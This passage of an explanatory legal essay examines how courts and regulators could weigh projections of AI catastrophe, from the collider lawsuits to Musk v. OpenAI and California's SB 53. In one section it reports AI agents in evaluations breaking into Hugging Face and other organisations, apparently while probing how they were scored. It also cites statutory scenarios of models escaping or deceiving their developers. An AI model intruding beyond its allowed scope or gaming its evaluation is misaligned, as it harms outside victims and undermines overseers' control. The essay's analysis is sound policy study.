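The thought experiment is convincing for very small probabilities, because a track record cannot distinguish a 1% risk from a one-in-a-million risk. Larger probabilities are easier to test. If a forecaster gave 10% to each of thirty unrelated disasters and none happened, the forecaster was either wrong or fairly lucky, since correct figures would produce that result only about 4% of the time. Even when forecasts can be scored, the objection about similar events remains, because skill at predicting other disasters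 might not extend to AI.

*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024), a reply to the essay by an employee of the forecasting website Metaculus, argued that putting probabilities on unique or rare events is useful in general and can be useful for policy. Carlsmith made a related point in 2021, that people's actions express bets about the future whether or not they write down a number. He thought a stated number, held lightly, made disagreement more productive than a phrase such as "significant risk". His six steps support this, since a critic can accept five of them and dispute the other. Some of the steps can also be checked by observation, because people would notice if AI systems caused a trillion dollars of damage.

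Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. In a comment at their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander accepted that the probabilities are unreliable but answered that uncertainty "cuts both ways". He argued that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and governments should also want policies that help if the risk is high.

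Narayanan and Kapoor would say that whoever wants to restrict people's freedom must first justify the restriction. Better forecasts would not settle who should bear that burden of proof. American statutes differ on who bears it, as the rulings on the Clean Air Act and on right whales showed.

The essay's argument is strongest against single numbers given without reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to forecasts of AI milestones, such as test scores or economic effects, because forecasters can build a track record on them. They also praise the tournament for publishing its participants' reasoning.

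### The International AI Safety Report

Courts mostly see climate projections in IPCC reports, and the nearest equivalent for AI is the International AI Safety Report. Governments commissioned it after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, England, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it. The second full edition came out in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and several international organisations nominated members of an advisory panel. Like IPCC reports, the International AI Safety Report reviews existing research and does not recommend particular policies.

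The two differ most in what governments do with the text. National representatives advise on drafts of the AI report, but the writers decide what it says. A government that nominated an adviser to Bengio's panel has therefore not agreed to any sentence in the report, whereas IPCC members agree to the sentences in their summary when they approve it. The AI report's process gives its writers more speed and independence. They produced two full editions in just over a year, while the IPCC takes about six years over each assessment. Speed is valuable because a leading forecaster in this field can change a forecast date by more than a year within three months.

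Bengio's team also has less evidence to assess. AI researchers have no equivalent of the climate modellers' ensemble, and much of the research on the newest systems comes from the companies that sell them or has not been peer reviewed. The team describes wide disagreement among experts about the danger that people might lose control of AI, and does not settle on a probability. The report is therefore a better source on what AI systems can do now and where experts disagree than on whether or when a catastrophe will occur.

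## AI catastrophe claims in court, and what the climate tests would ask of them

Years before lawyers argued about AI catastrophe, judges heard claims that a physics experiment might destroy the Earth. In March 2008, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring near Geneva where scientists collide subatomic particles. A woman brought a similar complaint in Germany. Their main difficulty was that the disaster they feared had never happened, so they had no past examples to cite. Anyone suing over AI catastrophe would face the same difficulty.

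### The collider suit in Hawaii

In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), Judge Helen Gillmor of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii set out the plaintiffs' three theories of harm from particle collisions in the Large Hadron Collider. The collisions might turn the Earth into a "strangelet", a lump of exotic matter. They might create a tiny black hole that swallowed the planet. Or they might produce a magnetic monopole, a hypothetical particle with only one magnetic pole, and start a runaway reaction. The government answered with a safety review from CERN, the European organisation that runs the collider. The review found no basis for concern.

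Gillmor did not decide who was right. The plaintiffs' only route into federal court was the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires agencies to study the environmental effects of a "major Federal action" before they take it. The United States had contributed $531 million, about 9% of the project's $5.84 billion cost, and had no vote on CERN's council. She ruled that so small a share, with no say in how the collider ran, was not a major federal action, as Legal Planet's *Can NEPA save the world?* explains.

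Wagner appealed and lost on standing. In *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), an unpublished ruling, three judges of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that he had to show a credible threat of harm and had alleged at most "potential adverse consequences". They added that he would have lost even if he had shown an injury, because an order in his favour would not have affected the collider. The United States did not control it, and nobody had properly served CERN with the suit.

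That lack of control would have defeated his case even if a black hole had been likely. The judges wrote little about the risk itself beyond saying that a "speculative fear of future harm" is not an injury. They discussed no physics, gave no probability and did not mention footnote 23 of *Massachusetts v. EPA*, under which a very grave harm can make up for a low probability. The ruling is therefore weak authority against a plaintiff with better evidence.

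A group of nuclear physicists, including two Nobel laureates, had offered the judges a broader reason to dismiss the case. In a brief from the Atlantic Legal Foundation (2009), a public-interest law group, they argued that the plaintiffs had no injury particular to themselves. The judges did not adopt this argument, which could bar any suit over human extinction because extinction would affect everyone alike.

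### What the German judges required

The German complaint got a fuller answer. A German citizen living in Zürich, about 220 kilometres from CERN, feared that the collider could destroy the Earth in less than five years. She wanted Germany, one of CERN's 20 member states, to press for a cap on collision energy. Lower courts refused to order this, and the Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2010) declined to take up her case in February 2010.

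The judges accepted a sliding scale like the one in footnote 23. The greater the possible harm to life, they wrote, the less probable it has to be before the state must protect people. Current science must practically rule out an apocalyptic outcome of a research project. If scientists are discussing an intelligible way a catastrophe could happen, or cannot entirely exclude one, the government must take precautions.

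She lost because a plaintiff must first show that a danger exists, however large the feared loss. She was "unable to give a coherent account of how her fears would come about", as translated in *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010). Nobody had published or even outlined some of the mechanisms she relied on, such as an "atto-quasar".

Physicists had evidence against her main fear. Cosmic rays have always struck the atmosphere and caused the same kind of collision without harm, and certain dense stars could not exist if tiny black holes could destroy them. This evidence resembles a hindcast because it tests the fear against events that have already happened. She replied that nobody had disproved the danger. The judges thought that if the state had to disprove every warning, it could not tell serious ones from idle prophecies, and anyone could block research by inventing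 a danger specific to it.

They also left it to the government to weigh the scientific opinions and checked only that it had done so responsibly. According to Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says*, a later German ruling relied on CERN's safety reports from 2003 and 2008. CERN had an interest in the result, as AI companies do when they test their own models, but any physicist could check its reasoning about cosmic rays.

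A warning about AI would probably get further under the German test. Prominent scientists have published accounts of how a catastrophe could happen, such as Carlsmith's six steps, and most of their colleagues have not ruled it out. Advanced AI also has no natural precedent that could reassure a judge. But the plaintiff would have to show that the state had done nothing, or that its precautions were wholly inadequate. Germany could point to the European Union's AI Act, and the judges would give the government wide latitude.

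### Stuart Russell's evidence in *Musk v. OpenAI*

The risk of human extinction from AI came up in an American trial in 2026. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, had sued the company, its chief executive Sam Altman and others, claiming that they had betrayed its charitable purpose by pursuing profit. That purpose included developing AI safely, so Musk called Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook, as an expert witness on AI's dangers.

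Russell's report offered four opinions, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026) lists:

- AI is a powerful and transformative technology.
- Without more work on understanding and controlling it, AI carries substantial risks of misuse, malfunction and harm to society.
- Companies and governments have strong incentives to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at almost everything, despite the danger.
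- If nobody deals with the risks adequately, they could become catastrophic.

At a deposition on 2 December 2025, a lawyer asked a witness who had written a textbook on AI whether there was a scientifically reliable way to put a percentage on extinction risk. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes his reply that this was "the right question". He could not say where the widely quoted estimates came from, and described a 25% figure from the economist Daron Acemoglu as a best guess. He said a reliable figure was very difficult to produce, partly because people do not understand how AI systems work.

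Russell compared the risk of extinction from AI with the risk he thought people would accept, about 1 in 100 million a year. He thought nothing the experts or company heads had said suggested the actual risk was anywhere near that low. Local News Matters reports that OpenAI's lawyer attributed to him a risk of 1 to 3% a year over ten years, while Musk's lawyers said he had only cited industry leaders' estimates. At those rates, the chance of extinction within the decade would be between 10 and 26%. Even the lower rate is a million times the risk Russell thought people would accept, so if it were a thousand times too high, the actual risk would still be a thousand times his threshold. But this margin for error helps his argument only if there is some evidence for the estimate, because a guess with no basis could be wrong by any factor.

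OpenAI asked the judge to exclude Stuart Russell as a witness. Its motion called him a "prominent AI doomer", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court*. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out that both Altman and Russell had signed a 2023 statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The contrast is embarrassing, but it doesn't rebut OpenAI's legal objection, because a company can believe that a risk is real and still object to a witness who puts a number on it without a method.

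### What the judge barred, and on what ground

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers limited Russell's evidence twice, for different reasons.

| Date in 2026 | Ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Admitted the first three opinions | Russell was qualified, and the opinions bore on Musk's claims |
| 25 March | Excluded the opinion on catastrophe | He was passing on other people's probabilities, which could unfairly prejudice the jury |
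| 30 April | Barred talk of "extinction" and "catastrophe" | The trial was not about the safety of AI |

In March she rejected OpenAI's argument that AI risk was irrelevant, but she excluded the fourth opinion because Musk's side had confirmed that Russell did not adopt the extinction probabilities as his own. An expert may base an opinion on other people's work, but cannot be "a conduit or transmitter for testimonial hearsay", meaning someone who just passes on statements by people the other side cannot cross-examine. She also relied on Rule 403, which lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value. OpenAI's lawyer had argued that jurors might start to worry about themselves and their families.

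The lawyers then disagreed about what she had decided. Piedmont Exedra reports that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, had prepared a slide mentioning the risk of a catastrophic event because he thought she had barred only numerical estimates. She sided with OpenAI. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) quotes her as saying, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." She added that a federal court might hold such a trial one day. Her main concern that morning was keeping the trial to its subject, although she also told Molo that Russell could testify to the risks she had found credible, which sounds like a judgement about reliability.

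The April ruling is therefore little guide to whether a court could rely on an extinction estimate. The March order is more informative because it concerns the support for the numbers. But Gonzalez Rogers did not examine any method of estimating the risk, or apply the *Daubert* factors to one, because no expert had endorsed a figure.

In the same order, she admitted the opinion of another of Musk's experts, the damages expert C. Paul Wazzan, that Musk's contributions accounted for 50 to 75% of OpenAI's value. Nobody can check that figure by experiment either, and OpenAI argued that no science supported the approach. But Wazzan had made the estimate himself and explained how, starting from Musk's share of the early funding. The judge wrote that the question was not whether she agreed with him. An AI expert who built an estimate of catastrophe and defended each step might have had a better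 chance than Russell did, at least on the hearsay point.

Russell told jurors about cybersecurity threats and misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend, according to eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case*. A live account, techyes' *Individual vs systemic risk* (2026), adds that he described algorithmic discrimination and large-scale job losses, and that an opposing lawyer objected that he was speculating. Russell had not assessed OpenAI's safety practices, so his evidence could not show that the company had broken a promise.

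KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that the nine jurors sided with OpenAI and that Musk said he would appeal. The jurors had heard no estimate of extinction risk, so their verdict did not evaluate one.

### A state sues an AI developer

Suppose a state with 10 million residents sues the developer of a leading AI model in federal court. The state claims that the company's next model could escape human control and kill people on a vast scale, and it asks the judge to stop the company from training the model until outside evaluators have approved the safeguards. The suit relies on the judge-made federal law of nuisance that states used against power companies in *American Electric Power v. Connecticut*. This example assumes that the law covers AI, which is doubtful.

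The company would first argue that the state has no standing. *American Electric Power* helps the state somewhat because the justices split four to four on whether states could sue private emitters over climate change, which left in place a lower court's ruling that they could. The state would also argue that *Massachusetts v. EPA* gives it special solicitude, and that footnote 23 of that case lets it rely on a small probability of an enormous harm.

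The numbers look impressive if the judge is willing to multiply. Carlsmith put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5.1%. Suppose this company would account for a fifth of the risk and the order would halve its share. The order would reduce the risk by

0.051 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.0051

or about half a percentage point. If the catastrophe killed all 10 million residents, the order would prevent about 51,000 expected deaths. Starting from the superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction by 2100, the same sum gives about 3,800. In the methyl bromide case, two to four expected cancers among an organisation's members were enough for standing.

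A sceptical judge would object that almost any guessed probability looks sufficient when the loss is large. Two of the three probabilities in that calculation are invented, and the other is one researcher's judgement, which he called unstable. Carlsmith's steps also resemble the chain of events in *Clapper*, where Justice Alito held that a threatened injury had to be "certainly impending", which a 5% risk is not. The state would have to rely on the alternative phrase, "substantial risk", and argue that people treat a 5% chance of death as substantial in every other part of life.

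Causation is simpler in an AI case than in a climate case. The carbon dioxide from five refineries mixes with everyone else's, so the plaintiffs in *Bellon* could not tie their injuries to it. A single AI model could cause a disaster, and investigators could probably trace it to the developer. But the developer would say that if it stopped, a rival would build the same model a few months later. Chief Justice Roberts made a similar point about emissions from other countries. In *Juliana*, Judge Staton would have counted delaying the harm as relief. The majority doubted that the order the plaintiffs sought would help enough, but did not base its decision on that doubt.

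The state could avoid Article III by suing in its own courts, as most climate plaintiffs seeking money have done.

### Whether the break-ins of 2026 are a present harm

In 2007 Massachusetts could point to land it was already losing to the sea. A state suing over AI in 2026 would look for a similar present harm. That July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part in the attack. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached the systems of three real organisations during evaluations it had set up wrongly.

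These were real intrusions, and connecting them to the companies requires no scenario or model. They also show that a leading developer can lose control of its agents during a test, a possibility that a judge in 2025 might have called speculative.

They match sea-level rise less well in other ways. The victims were private organisations, so a state would need to show an intrusion into its own computers or a cost of its own. The harm would also have to change in kind, not only in size. A sea that has risen 20 centimetres and rises 40 more does the same kind of damage to more land, and physics explains why it keeps rising. A break-in would lead to mass deaths only if several other things happened, such as agents gaining lasting control of something dangerous and people failing to stop them. METR thought the agents at Hugging Face had mainly been trying to find out how the evaluation scored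 them.

The Supreme Court also treats a past injury as weak evidence of a future one. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), police had put a man in a chokehold, and the Court held that he could not get an order against chokeholds without showing that officers would probably choke him again. The state could meet that test more easily if it claimed only that more break-ins were likely, since there had been several within months and the projected harm would be of the same kind as the present one. But the judge could then order only better containment of agents, and the case would no longer involve the projection of catastrophe.

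### Getting the projection admitted

The state's lawyers would do best to offer their evidence in separate parts. METR's trend in the length of software tasks that AI can complete is the easiest to admit, because other researchers can test the method, METR publishes ranges of uncertainty, and results from new models soon show whether the trend is holding. The company would object that skill at software tasks does not make an AI dangerous, and the judge might admit the trend only as evidence of capability.

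A probability of catastrophe is much harder to admit as evidence. To get one admitted, the state would cite Judge Sessions's decision to admit James Hansen's prediction about ice sheets, which nobody could test in advance either. The expert could also follow Carlsmith's method, explain the evidence for each step and give a range instead of a single figure. That would answer any objection that the expert was only repeating someone else's number.

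The company would reply that Hansen had much more to go on. Ice sheets had collapsed before, satellites were measuring the loss of ice, and other glaciologists shared his basic concern. An AI expert could cite other scientists' concern and some measurements of capability, but no earlier catastrophe. Under *Joiner*, a judge could easily find the gap between software tests and human extinction too great, and the state would have to show that its expert had enough data. In cross-examination, the company would also bring up the deposition of Russell, one of the field's best-known experts, who agreed that a reliable percentage was very hard to give.

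The company's own statements may be more useful to the state than any expert. Under the federal rules, a party's statement is not hearsay when the other side uses it against that party. The state could therefore introduce the company's published safety reports, or a warning its chief executive signed on its behalf. Warnings from a rival's chief executive would still be hearsay. The 2023 statement also contains no probability.

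The prejudice that troubled Gonzalez Rogers would matter less here, because a judge normally decides without a jury whether to issue an order of this kind. Sessions thought a bench trial justified a liberal approach to expert evidence. A judge who doubted the figure could admit it and give it little weight. An expert's estimate is therefore more likely to be heard in a suit for an order than in a suit for damages.

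### Proving a risk at trial

The civil standard requires a party to show that the facts it must establish are more likely than not true, and the existence of a risk can be one of those facts. The state would therefore not have to prove that a catastrophe itself is more likely than not. If the judge decided that a 1% risk of mass death was enough to justify the order, the state would have to show that the true risk was probably at least 1%. In the German case against RWE, the court found a 1% risk over thirty years too small, but the feared harm was shallow water in one house.

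Even so, the state would struggle to prove the 1%. It could call AI experts, whose median estimate of extinction by 2100 in the forecasting tournament was 3%, but the company could call superforecasters, whose median was below half a percent. The judge would have no hindcast to help choose between them. In the Vermont trial, Christy and Hansen disagreed about ice but accepted the same satellite data, whereas AI experts can disagree by a factor of ten without disputing any measurement. Because the state has the burden of proof, it would lose if the judge found both sides equally convincing.

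If the company called no AI scientist, as Montana called no climate scientist in *Held*, the judge might accept the state's claim of danger without examining the models closely. An AI company would have reason to avoid disputing the science, since its own researchers might have to testify about warnings they had written. It would more likely do as the oil companies did, conceding that advanced AI carries risks and arguing that rivals would take the same risks anyway.

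### What a judge could order

An order to one company about one model is closer to what courts normally do than the economy-wide plan at issue in *Juliana*. Judges have long ordered owners to stop running dangerous industrial plants, and the state could specify the tests it wanted.

Nobody knows which tests would be enough. A judge could order the company to prove the model safe, but that may not be possible at present, and accepting any test would achieve little. The court might also have to supervise the testing through several generations of models. If Congress set up an agency to regulate advanced AI, the company could argue that the new law had displaced the nuisance claim, as the Clean Air Act displaced the one over emissions in *American Electric Power*.

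Awarding damages after a disaster would be a poor substitute for acting beforehand. NTD gives OpenAI's value at the time of the trial as $852 billion. A disaster that cost $10 trillion would cost nearly twelve times that, so the victims could not recover most of their losses even if they took the whole company. After an extinction there would be nobody to compensate. This is the best reason for a court to act on a projection, although it does not make the projection more accurate.

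### If a regulator acts first

A regulator's rule would stand a much better chance than a nuisance suit. Suppose Congress used the Clean Air Act's phrase "may reasonably be anticipated" and told an agency to require outside testing of any AI model that met that standard for endangering the public. The agency writes the rule, citing the International AI Safety Report and METR's measurements, and developers challenge it in court.

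The agency would start with the deference that courts showed in *Baltimore Gas* and in the 2012 endangerment ruling, which did not require EPA to put a number on the danger. Under the seal case, an agency can also use projections that become less certain further into the future if it admits their limits. Admitting that experts disagree about AI would therefore help the agency, though the same admission could get an expert's testimony rejected at trial.

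The developers would have three useful replies. First, they could argue that the agency had used the wrong model, as EPA did when it applied a gas dispersion model to a chemical that is solid at room temperature. A rule that treated a long software time horizon as proof of danger would be open to that objection. Second, they could point out that the International AI Safety Report does not settle on a probability, and third, that governments have not approved its text.

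Their third reply would depend on the statute. If Congress had written "likely" instead of "may reasonably be anticipated", the developers could cite *Maine Lobstermen*, in which the D.C. Circuit rejected the use of worst-case modelling to show what was likely. A 5% chance of catastrophe would then not meet the standard, even if everyone accepted the figure. After *Loper Bright*, the judges would interpret the statute for themselves, so an agency that read an old law on consumer products or telecommunications as covering AI could not expect deference.

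Deference would also protect an agency that decided the danger was too speculative to regulate. The agency would have to explain its decision and answer the main evidence against it, but challengers could not win merely by showing that many scientists disagreed. The German judges treated the collider the same way.

### Statutes that define catastrophic risk

Legislatures can spare courts most of these questions by deciding in advance that a risk deserves attention. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced models will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The law lists the kinds of incident that qualify, including expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful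 human oversight, and a model evading its developer's control.

Large developers must publish how they assess and manage such risks, follow what they publish, and report serious incidents to the state. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which reach $1 million per violation. In most cases the attorney general would have to prove that a company failed to publish a document, broke its own rules or hid an incident. The attorney general would not have to prove that a catastrophe was likely, and a public official enforcing a state law in state court does not need to show a personal injury.

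Courts may still need projections to apply the definitions. For example, developers must report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. A company that did not report such an episode could argue that the risk had not materially increased, and the judge would need evidence about what the episode implied for the future. The harm in question is far smaller than in an extinction claim, though. An expert on cyberattacks can say something useful about $1 billion of damage, because attacks of roughly that size have happened.

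New York's legislature went further with the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill, as passed, barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage. To enforce the ban, a court would have had to judge the risk before any harm occurred, much as in the hypothetical nuisance suit. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with lawmakers on changes that brought it closer to California's law.

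A challenge to either statute would probably begin with arguments about who may regulate. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, on grounds such as interference with interstate commerce and conflict with federal law. The oil companies in *Suncor* rely on similar arguments, and a court can accept them without deciding whether the danger is real.

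Developers could also argue that a state violates their freedom of speech by making them publish statements about catastrophe, and the quality of the evidence might matter here too. In *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), the Ninth Circuit blocked California from requiring a cancer warning on products containing the weedkiller glyphosate, because scientists disagreed about whether it causes cancer. A law that made every AI company warn of extinction could be challenged on the same ground. SB 53 is safer because it lets each company give its own assessment in its own words, even if that assessment is that the risk is remote.
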